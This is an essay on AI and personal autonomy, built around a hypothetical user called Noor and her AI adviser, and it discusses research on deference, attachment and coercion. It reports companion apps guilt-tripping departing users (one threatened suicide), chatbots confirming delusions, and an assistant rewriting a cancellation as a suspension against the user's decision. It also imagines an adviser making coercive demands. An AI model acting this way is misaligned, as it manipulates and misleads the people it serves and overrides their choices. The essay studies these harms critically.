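If Noor always follows the adviser, she will be right 80 times. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, with no special insight into which half, she will be right only 72 or 73 times. She can beat 80 only if she often recognises the 13 questions on which she is right and it is wrong. So if she wants good answers and knows these figures, she has a reason of her own to defer, and deferring looks like an exercise of autonomy.

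Raz's test applies to each person and each subject separately. The adviser might pass it on rents and employment law but fail it on whether Noor's father would accept a stranger in his house. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. The aid was therefore not an authority for those six, though most of their colleagues had reason to follow it.

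In the coin-flip trial, the same AI passed the test for one part of the job and failed it for another. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. If so, the analysts had good reason to trust the agent's programming. But a coin flip can't identify the better of two defensible options, so on judgement calls they did no better by following the agent than they would have by flipping a coin. The analysts seem to have extended their trust in the agent's programming to its judgement calls without good reason.

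Raz added that an authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Few people want to choose their own dose of antibiotics, but most would want to choose whom to marry, even if an expert could choose better. Noor's decision about her father seems more like choosing whom to marry. Part of what she owes him may be to think the decision through herself, and he might reasonably feel hurt to learn that she had left him because an adviser's score favoured Lisbon.

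### What people lose by deferring

People who get better answers by deferring may understand less of what they are doing. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, though they then finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may have delegated more because they were already struggling. Either way, they ended up with work that looked complete but that they could not judge.

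Skills may also fade without practice. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Some worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something." Another compared growing trust in AI to using a maps app, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. These are impressions, and nobody tested whether their skills had declined. More than half also said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so they were still checking a good deal of it.

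People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Most people today can't navigate by the stars, and they govern their lives no worse for it. The skills that matter most here are the ones a person needs to tell whether the authority deserves her trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears away these skills, while companies and governments count on people to oversee it. Their paper doesn't report an experiment, but it identifies a real weakness in the case for deferring. Noor may have had good grounds for trusting the adviser when she began, but years later she may be unable to notice that those grounds no longer hold.

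Raz's theory leaves her some protection. He pointed out that a mistake can be obvious without being large. If exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction, anyone can see without redoing the sum that a whole-number total is wrong. Noor could similarly reject advice to take a job that closed last week. She can also judge the adviser by its results on questions that are settled quickly, such as train times or the weather. But she can't judge its advice about moving this way, because she will never see how life would have gone had she stayed. An adviser could also be right 80% of the time overall and still be consistently biased on the subject that matters most to her.

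In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when an AI departs from a decision the user has already made. In an experiment with 360 people, some assistants were told to write a letter cancelling an arrangement but wrote one suspending it instead, based on earlier conversations with the user. Of the people whose assistant did this, 75% sent the suspension letter, including eleven who still said they ultimately wanted to cancel. The others may have come to prefer suspension, but these eleven acted on the assistant's judgement instead of their own.

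Deferring can also be reasonable for each person but bad for the group. Suppose eleven people like Noor, each right 65% of the time, vote independently on a yes-or-no question. The majority will be right about 85% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, as the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 predicts. If all eleven defer to the adviser, each improves from 65% to 80%, but the group falls from 85% to 80%. The group will also be unanimous when it is wrong, so no dissenter will alert the rest. Real people share newspapers and prejudices, so their mistakes are never fully independent and the group's advantage is smaller, but they lose whatever independence they had if they all defer to the same AI.

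An agent that picks the same options in 91% of runs would have this effect on research. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus. Using the same method will not always lead teams to the same conclusion, though. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two agents that repeatedly analysed whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Giving them a researcher's prior opinion changed their methods and how they described the results, but not their conclusions. In the farming trial, by contrast, the choice of methods largely predicted the recommendation.

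### Were the analysts' choices their own?

The answer depends on which account of autonomy or free will one accepts, and on what was going on in the analyst's mind. The same results could have come from an analyst who listened to the agent's argument and agreed with it, one who consciously left the matter to the agent, or one who went along with the agent without deciding to and later mistook its view for her own.

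| Analyst | Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires | Responsiveness to reasons | History of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the argument | Her own | Her own | Mostly her own, though she heard one side |
| Knowingly left it to the agent | Her own, if she is content to rely on it | Her own, if she would catch a serious error | Her own, if she had grounds for her trust |
| Drifted along, then claimed the view | Her own, on the usual reading | Probably her own | Doubtful |

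In Frankfurt's theory, whether people act freely depends on whether they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. The third analyst is satisfied with her choice and would say she made it on professional grounds, so on the usual reading she acted freely. But she approves of a motive she has misidentified. If she learned about the coin, she might stop approving, or she might not mind and say the method was sound anyway.

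Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the same process could have led her to choose differently for a sufficient reason. If the process was "analyse the data with the agent's help", it almost certainly could have. She would have objected to a plainly absurd method, and the agent had instructions to give way to clear data. If the process was "accept what the agent recommends", she was responding to reasons only when the agent did. On their account, she must recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern, but she need act on a sufficient reason in only one possible situation. An analyst who knows the methods and still reads the agent's work would notice many kinds of serious flaw, so she probably meets this requirement. If she had stopped reading the work, she might not. If she does meet it, she is responsible for the report she signs, and a client who lost money through a careless choice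 of method could fairly blame her for not asking about the alternative.

The analyst who agreed with the agent from the start fares worst under historical accounts of autonomy. The agent did not alter her values or her ability to reflect, and nothing prevented her from questioning its advice. But it gave her a preference before she had one, along with the reasons she would later give for it, and she never compared that preference with anything of her own. By this standard, an analyst who took a side before hearing the agent's case, then changed her mind, may have chosen more autonomously because she had a view to test the argument against.

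The stakes also matter. An analyst who borrows a way of weighting farms has given up very little of her life to someone else's judgement, and may be glad to save the time. If Noor lets the adviser decide how much her father should count against her career, and later remembers the answer as something she had always believed, she has taken from the adviser one of the values she is supposed to govern herself by. On the reasons-responsive account, she would still be responsible for leaving him as long as she could recognise reasons to stay and would come home if she heard he had had a stroke.

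## Attachment and devotion to an AI

Someone who defers to an adviser because of its record has a reason to stop when the record gets worse, but someone who loves it may forgive its mistakes or find excuses for them. In the fourth version of her story, Noor has come to love the adviser and moves to Lisbon partly to please it. This does not necessarily make her a captive, since people also leave home for a husband or for God, and hardly anyone thinks that all of them lack free will.

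### How a user becomes devoted

*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a Massachusetts woman, identified as Vera, who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude declared their love for each other. She says she had not set out to find a companion and "it just kind of happened."

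Someone who feels affection like Vera's is a devoted follower only if they also believe that the AI has some special insight and stop listening to people who might contradict it. Frequent contact makes both more likely. If Noor talks to the adviser every evening, she has less time for her friends and so hears fewer doubts about what it tells her.

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber called authority charismatic when people obey a leader because they think he has exceptional or even superhuman gifts. He contrasted it with authority based on tradition or legal rules. On his account, charisma depends on whether followers believe the leader has these gifts, not on whether he does. An AI could therefore have charismatic authority without any inner life or any aim of leading people.

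Weber thought charismatic authority was unstable because leaders have to keep proving themselves and lose their followers if they fail for too long. An AI can prove itself in small ways every day, by answering a tax question correctly or remembering the name of a father's nurse. These successes show competence and a good memory, but Noor may wrongly take them as evidence that the AI knows how she should live.

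Weber's leaders also had communities of disciples, whereas Noor may be her adviser's only follower. She would then have no fellow believers to shame her into staying, but also none who might admit to doubts.

### The dispute over brainwashing

The journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950 while writing about communist China. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton then interviewed forty people who had been through Chinese "thought reform". In 1961 he listed eight features of the settings that produced it, including control over what people could hear and say, and a doctrine that nobody could question. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Margaret Singer and others argued that some new religious movements used similar methods on recruits.

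The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this claim by studying people who attended Unification Church workshops. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who joined left within about two years. In 1987, a board of the American Psychological Association declined to accept a report by a task force that Singer led, saying it lacked scientific rigour. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the question itself.

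Barker's results are strong evidence against an irresistible recruiting technique, but weaker evidence about the minority who stay for decades. Benjamin Zablocki, one of the few sociologists who defended the idea of brainwashing, thought it explained how groups keep members, by making it emotionally very hard to leave, rather than how they recruit them. The term "high-control group" avoids the dispute because it describes what a group does, such as cutting members off from money or outsiders, and doesn't depend on a theory of what happens in their minds.

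Zablocki's distinction is useful for AI whether or not he was right about brainwashing, because an AI could be very good at winning people's affection and still be easy to leave.

### Four weeks with a friendly AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of how attachment to an AI develops. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute asked 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and tool-like to warm and friend-like. They randomly assigned each participant one version and one topic, either their personal lives or British politics.

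In the first conversation, people found the friend-like versions 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had become less engaged by the friend-like versions and more engaged by the tool-like ones. They never found the friend-like versions more helpful.

Each week, participants also rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher over the month with the friend-like versions. It grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friend-like ones, while participants came to feel less understood by the AI. Addiction researchers similarly distinguish between liking something and wanting it, since a person can keep wanting something that she enjoys less and less.

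Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. Some of that sadness may have been about the study ending, since it paid £12 an hour and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed it. But everyone earned the same rate, so pay cannot explain why the friend-like versions made people sadder.

After a month of contact, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. 44% said goodbye, although it took time and earned them nothing extra. In a separate study, people who had talked with the AI only once had about half the odds of saying goodbye, which works out to roughly 28%. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so the month of contact may not have caused the difference.

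On average, the friend-like versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the tool-like ones. Moderately friendly versions got the most, but the coldest version also got many. Some of the 44% who said goodbye were probably just being polite, as people often are to machines. Still, those who said goodbye had rated their sadness at 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who did not.

Kirk and colleagues also found that sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell in 23% of participants, a pattern they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a friend-like version instead of a tool-like one, or for every 11 among people who also discuss their personal lives. However, they counted people based only on the direction of the changes, so they could have included someone whose feelings had barely changed.

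The trial also suggests how people come to credit an AI with special insight. Even participants whose version had no memory of earlier conversations felt that the friendly versions had adapted to them personally. In separate tests, Kirk and colleagues found that making the model friendlier also made it much more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. People may therefore feel that an AI understands them when it is only being warm and agreeable.

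None of this shows that ordinary users become devoted. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people's bonds with robots and chatbots can matter a great deal to them, but that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. The four-week trial found neither harm nor benefit to mental health from the friend-like versions.

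Using an AI may also distance people from others even if they feel no affection for it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used AI mainly to get work done. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03) and saw more people in person, partly because they asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from the AI. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. A useful AI adviser could therefore leave Noor with fewer people to talk to, even if she isn't attached to it.

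### Apps that discourage people from leaving

Some AI companions make it harder to leave by pressuring users who say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate a user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

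| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, said that leaving would hurt the companion, or described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, which shows that an AI companion can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

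The researchers then tested whether the tactics work on people. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average when Jessie replied with a simple farewell, and for 98 seconds when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing.

When Noor tried to close her account, her adviser told her that it would have nobody once she was gone. The most similar reply in the experiment was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It kept people in the chat for 42 seconds, the smallest effect of the five tactics. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept people talking. Curiosity kept them talking when Jessie hinted at something more to say, and the other tactics mostly made people angry enough to send a few more messages. Three-quarters of the people who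 kept writing said again that they were leaving.

On this evidence, the tactics can delay people from leaving but do not prevent it. However, the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt may affect people more after two years. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Companions begged for love, claimed to need care and pushed for a more intense relationship than the user wanted. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to show how often this happens, but someone who believed that threat would find it far harder to leave than Jessie's users did.

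Devoted users can also lose a companion when an update changes its personality. Some people respond to such a change with grief, according to Boles (2026) in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments rarely last long enough to show what happens to people who come to treat an AI as an authority on their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The study comes from Anthropic and two outside research groups. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

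The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways. The AI might distort her beliefs about reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. She might let it make value judgements for her, such as whether her partner is a good person. Or she might let it choose her actions, for instance by sending messages it wrote without changing them. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and severe potential for the other two was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

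These figures measure the potential for harm. About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had acted in a way that did not reflect her values. Some users regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never tell it.

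Potential harm was most likely to become actual harm when users were strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. Some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. But a single AI model rated both the attachment and the harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation might have scored high on both.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got a smaller share, probably because many of those users already regretted what they had done. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect harm that users have not noticed, which is a problem for any company that trains its models on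 ratings.

### Prophets, delusions and how common they are

Some of the most serious conversations that Sharma and colleagues found were religious. Users said that they were prophets, chosen ones or God, and the AI replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, the AI agreed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. Usually the user suggested the belief, the AI agreed, and the user added to it. This reverses the roles in Weber's theory, because the user becomes the prophet and the AI acts as an unquestioning disciple.

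In 2025, psychiatrists in San Francisco reported a similar case, in which a 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She had no history of psychosis, but she had been going without sleep and taking prescription stimulants, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several.

The same year, *The New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked it dozens of times whether this was real, and it said yes. He stopped believing this after he described the theory to a different chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly false.

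Journalists have also reported on loosely connected online groups whose members share mystical messages from their chatbots, often about spirals. Estimates of how many people belong are guesswork.

No one knows how many people become deluded because of a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and one person may account for many of them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. But schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so many of these users would have been ill without ChatGPT. To find out how many became ill because of it, researchers would need to follow similar people with and without heavy AI use.

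### Does devotion take away free will?

Frankfurt argued in his later work that love often limits what people can bring themselves to do. A mother may find it unthinkable to abandon her child, however good the reasons. He did not think this made her less free, because she doesn't want to be able to abandon the child. The same is true of Noor's love for the adviser, as long as she is wholeheartedly glad of it.

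Fischer and Ravizza would probably hold her responsible for her actions if she would disobey the adviser for a good enough reason, such as her father having a stroke. Most devoted people seem able to disobey for such a reason. Most of the recruits Barker studied left the Unification Church, and some of them had presumably been sincere believers.

A delusion can do more damage. When the adviser misled Noor about her sister, she could have corrected the mistake by phoning her sister. Some users Sharma and colleagues describe treated every event as further proof of a conspiracy, so a sister who denied it would have become a suspect. A person in this state may reason well about everything else and still be unable to recognise reasons that bear on her delusion. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she may then lose her free will over what she does because of the delusion, whether or not she loves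 the AI.

Devotion more often threatens autonomy, and people have proposed various ways to tell a devoted person who governs her own life from a captive. An obvious test is whether she can leave. Noor can delete the adviser in a minute, whereas members of some high-control groups would lose their home, job and family by leaving. But Noor might grieve for months, and Zablocki would count that grief as a barrier to leaving.

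Such grief is not always evidence of captivity, since anyone who could leave a marriage without pain probably wasn't much in love. The source of the pain matters more. Noor would miss the adviser because she valued its company, and that kind of pain is part of caring about anything. If the adviser threatened to kill itself, or had talked her out of seeing her friends, it would have made leaving harder for reasons unrelated to how good the relationship was. Having no friends to go back to would also worsen her exit option, meaning what she would have left if she stopped following the adviser.

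Brooks could have stopped using ChatGPT at any time, but for three weeks he had no reason to think he should. Then a second opinion freed him. This suggests that a devoted person should be able to hear from people who disagree, and that her devotion is more clearly her own if it survives what they say. She can't be required to listen to critics all the time, or no hermit or enclosed nun could be autonomous. But a nun who knew the outside world before she entered the convent, and can still write to her family, is in a different position from a follower whose AI warns her that her family is against her.

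Many philosophers would instead ask whether she endorses her devotion when she reflects on it. The users who said "it wasn't me" did not endorse what they had done. But reflection is least reliable when the AI has supplied the beliefs a person relies on while reflecting. Most of the users who adopted distorted beliefs kept believing them, and would presumably have endorsed them.

Christman's historical account suggests a stricter version, in which Noor must also accept how she came to feel as she does. She might feel differently about the adviser if she learned that its maker had tuned its warmth to sell subscriptions. Or she might not mind, just as people don't mind when they learn that a mutual friend arranged their first meeting. It would then be hard to deny that the love was her own.

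Noor could pass all of these tests because she has stopped wanting anything else. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called preferences that adjust to what is available adaptive preferences, like those of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He proposed that if a person's preferences are autonomous, a change in what is available to her should not by itself reverse which of two things she prefers. Suppose Noor used to prefer an evening with friends to an evening with the adviser. Her friends drift away, and now she says that she would choose the adviser even if they came back. By Elster's standard, her new preference is suspect because it reversed after her friends became unavailable.

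Noor may, however, have discovered that the adviser is better company than her friends. Elster thought that preferences people learn from experience tend to last, while those they adopt out of resignation tend to reverse when the lost option returns. Noor could test hers by spending a few weeks with her friends again, without the adviser. If she still prefers the adviser afterwards, she probably learned that preference from experience.

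Critics of the idea of adaptive preferences worry that it gives outsiders an excuse to dismiss what poor or isolated people say they want. A housebound man with no living relatives may love his AI companion because nobody visits him. He may still know that he would prefer human company if he could get it. His love for the companion may be a sensible response to a bad situation, and taking the companion away would leave him with nobody.

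## Powers granted by an AI: gifts, offers and conditions

The housebound man depends on his AI for company, but a person can also depend on an AI for what it enables her to do. In the fifth version of Noor's story, she speaks no Portuguese and can do the job in Lisbon only while the adviser interprets for her. She doesn't have to love the adviser to depend on it, and it hasn't deceived her. It has given her a new option, and it isn't obvious how an extra option could make anyone less free.

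### Freedom as what a person can do

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), measures freedom by a person's capabilities, the kinds of life she has a real opportunity to lead. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Noor may already have had a legal right to work in Lisbon, but it was of little use to her until she could talk to her colleagues.

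By this standard, AI already makes many people freer. An app that describes what a phone's camera sees lets a blind man read his post without asking a neighbour. People who can't program can now produce working software. In an analysis of coding sessions with Claude, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so they mostly chose the goals and left the methods to the AI. Future systems might give people far better memories or decades more of healthy life. On Sen's view, an AI that could safely provide these things and didn't would leave people less free than they could be.

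Sen also thinks that freedom depends on how an outcome comes about. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines Kim, who wants to spend Sunday at home. If thugs order him to stay indoors, he is where he would have chosen to be, but they have still taken some of his freedom. Similarly, Noor gains opportunities as soon as the adviser starts interpreting, but her freedom also depends on who can stop it and on what terms.

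### How withdrawing a gift can become a threat

Robert Nozick's paper "Coercion" (1969) shaped most later work on such terms. Suppose the adviser tells Noor that it will stop interpreting if she ever consults a rival AI. On a simplified version of Nozick's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the adviser coerces her if and only if:

1. it aims to stop her from consulting a rival;
2. it communicates a claim to her;
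3. the claim indicates that, if she consults a rival, the adviser will do something that makes consulting one worse for her than not doing so;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she does not consult a rival;
6. part of her reason is to make the adviser less likely to do what it said.

Ordinary offers can have the same structure. A travel agent will provide a holiday if the customer pays and won't if she doesn't. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, which he describes as the normal, natural or expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. People can normally keep their wallets without getting hurt, so the robber makes a threat. They don't normally get free holidays, so the travel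 agent makes an offer.

So an offer can turn into a threat without any change in its wording. If the adviser states its condition before Noor has ever used it as an interpreter, she can refuse and be no worse off. If it interprets for her without conditions for two years and then states the condition, she will lose something she has come to count on if she refuses. The condition can then be a threat even if the adviser never owed her the service. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, cites Daniel Lyons's example of a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give, and the demand may be just, but it is still a coercive threat.

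A baseline set only by expectations would let some wrongdoers present threats as offers. Nozick imagines a slave-owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. The proposal looks like an offer because the slave expects a beating. It looks like a threat only against a moralised baseline, set by what ought to happen. Similarly, if an adviser regularly cut Noor off for no reason, she would come to expect it and might see any promise of reliable service as an offer.

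When the expected and moral baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline. An addict whose dealer demands a favour on top of the usual $20 prefers the expected baseline, even though morally the dealer should not be selling drugs. On this test, both proposals count as threats.

Alan Wertheimer's account relies on the moral baseline alone. On his account, a proposal is a coercive threat if refusing would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, often because the proposer would violate her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. If the company promised Noor two years of interpreting and she moved because of that promise, a threat to stop early could meet both conditions. If she stops paying her bill, ending the service is ordinary commerce, like cutting off a customer's electricity.

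According to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, Harry Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline". One of his reasons was that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected but is only making them a poorer offer. On this baseline, we subtract everything the adviser contributes, which leaves Noor with no interpreter, so withdrawing the service seems not to threaten her. But Frankfurt attached a condition. In a passage that Zimmerman quotes, he says a butcher's price rise contains no threat as long as the butcher isn't taking improper advantage of having the customer in his power. Whether the adviser has Noor in its power depends largely on what she would have left without it.

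### What it would cost to leave

Suppose Noor's life is worth 40 to her without the granted power and 100 with it, so losing the power would leave her 60 worse off. If the adviser demands something in return for continuing to grant it, she is better off complying as long as doing so lowers that value by less than 60. In general, the most the adviser can demand is the difference between the value of keeping the power and the value of her exit option.

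At first, no demand can leave Noor worse off than before she accepted the power, because she can always go back to a life worth 40. But suppose her old professional skills decay while the adviser does more of her work, so her exit option falls to 20. The gap is now 80. If the adviser makes a demand that costs her 70, complying leaves her with 30. She has good reason to comply, since leaving would give her only 20, but she would have had 40 if she had never accepted the power.

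Other people's decisions can widen the gap further. If most workers accept similar powers, employers may stop hiring anyone without them. Suppose this reduces the value of Noor's exit option to 5. The value of her life with the power also falls, to 95, because her abilities no longer stand out.

| Noor's situation | With the power | Exit option | Most the AI can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has just accepted | 100 | 40 | 60 |
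| Her old skills have decayed | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Her skills have decayed and most others have accepted | 95 | 5 | 90 |

Noor could have kept up her skills by practising them, but she can't avoid the change in what employers expect. That change would also hurt people who refused the power from the start. Something like this may happen in research. Anthropic, reporting on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, suggests that coding agents could widen disparities in resources. A researcher who prefers to work without an agent might then have to compete with colleagues who produce much more.

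Competition between suppliers can shrink the gap even when people depend heavily on a power. If a rival could interpret for Noor equally well and switching would cost her 10, she could leave the adviser and still have 90. The adviser could then demand no more than 10, even though Noor would still be helpless in Lisbon without an interpreter.

There is some evidence that AI can stop people from building the skills they would need without it. In a randomised trial, Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks using a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

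The developers' scores varied with how they used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. They chose these approaches themselves, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. The trial also measured a failure to learn a new skill within an hour, whereas Noor's old skills decay over years. The closest parallel in her life would be living in Lisbon without learning any Portuguese. An adviser that let her try each sentence first might be less convenient but would gradually improve her exit option.

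### Offers that coerce

Zimmerman argues that even a genuine offer can be coercive, depending on how the recipient came to need it. In one of his examples, a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job. The man would otherwise starve, so he is glad to get the offer. The owner of the only other factory on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

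On his account, an offer is coercive only if the recipient would strongly prefer to have started from a different situation, that situation was feasible, and the person making the offer actively prevented it. Someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick man an outrageous price coerces him, but a seller who can charge that price because an accident destroyed everyone else's supply exploits him without coercing him.

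The adviser's later offers could be coercive in this sense if its owner bought up rival interpreters and closed them, or if the adviser talked Noor out of Portuguese lessons so that she would keep needing it. If it is just the only interpreter good enough for her job, it can exploit her but not coerce her. Zimmerman accepts that a man washed ashore by a storm is as unfree to look for better work as a man who was kidnapped. So Noor might have equally few options whether or not the adviser coerces her.

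Zimmerman also requires that refusing be much worse than complying. After Noor's skills have decayed, her exit option is 20. If the adviser asks for something that would take 5 from her, she will have 95 if she complies and 20 if she refuses, a difference of 75. If the request would take 75 from her, she will have 25 if she complies, and the difference is only 5. The smaller demand puts more pressure on her because she has far more to lose by refusing it. An AI that wanted reliable obedience could therefore ask its followers for many small favours.

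Coercion doesn't usually destroy free will as Fischer and Ravizza understand it. Noor complies because she has a good reason to, and she would refuse if the reasons changed enough. She loses the option of keeping the power without meeting the condition. She may also remain responsible for what she does. Under Wertheimer's test, a threatened beating might leave someone no choice but to sign a contract, but still leave her a choice about whether to commit murder. The fear of losing her interpreter might excuse Noor for telling a small lie, but hardly for helping the adviser to defraud a client.

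### Offers that are too attractive

An offer can also worry people because it is so good. The Belmont Report (1979), which set out ethical principles for American research on human subjects, distinguishes coercion, which involves a threat of harm, from undue influence, which involves an excessive or improper reward. Research ethicists often call undue influence "undue inducement". They fear that a large payment will lead people to ignore risks they would otherwise take seriously.

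An AI could offer rewards much larger than any research payment. If it offered Noor thirty more years of health in return for accepting a permanent brain implant, she might barely read the conditions. But the size of the reward can't be the whole problem, because a large benefit is a good reason to accept a large risk. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2021) tested whether larger payments make patients less sensitive to risk. In two real clinical trials, they randomly varied the payment offered to patients deciding whether to join. They found no evidence of the effect, but the payments were at most $500, so the result is weak evidence about offers of extra decades of life. A reward of any size puts Noor's autonomy at risk if it stops her from weighing what she would give up. If she can describe the drawbacks accurately and still wants the implant, it is hard to see why the offer would count as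 undue influence.

### How an extra option can do harm

Gerald Dworkin argues in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" that an additional option can hurt even someone who chooses well. People often assume it can't because, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* explains, "you don't have to take the additional option." David Velleman develops Dworkin's point in *Against the Right to Die*, using examples from Dworkin and the economist Thomas Schelling. A union leader bargains better if the members have not authorised a pay cut, because then the employer can't press for one. A night cashier is safer if he can't open the safe, because robbers have no reason to threaten him. Both would be worse off with the extra option even if they never made a mistake.

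Being given an option also means you can no longer avoid choosing. If someone invites you to dinner, you can no longer be absent without having declined. Velleman thinks this matters most when other people will expect you to justify your choice. His main concern is that a patient with a recognised right to euthanasia may have to justify staying alive, which nobody would have asked of them before.

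Before the adviser could interpret, Noor stayed near her father because she couldn't have done the job in Lisbon. Once it offers to interpret, staying means turning the job down. Her father may start apologising for holding her back, and her friends may ask what she is afraid of. Even if staying is still best for her, she can no longer stay without having chosen to. Velleman adds that asking people in advance whether they want an option often does the same harm as offering it.

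The adviser could avoid some of this pressure by making the offer privately, since much of it comes from other people knowing she has a choice. It could also not make the offer, but then it would be deciding which choices she gets to make. Many valuable freedoms have brought similar pressure. When professions opened to women, some who preferred to stay at home had to start explaining why, but few people think this was a reason to keep the professions closed. Velleman's argument shows that "she can always say no" isn't a complete defence of an offer, but the option may still be worth having despite the pressure.

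### Help that leaves less to do

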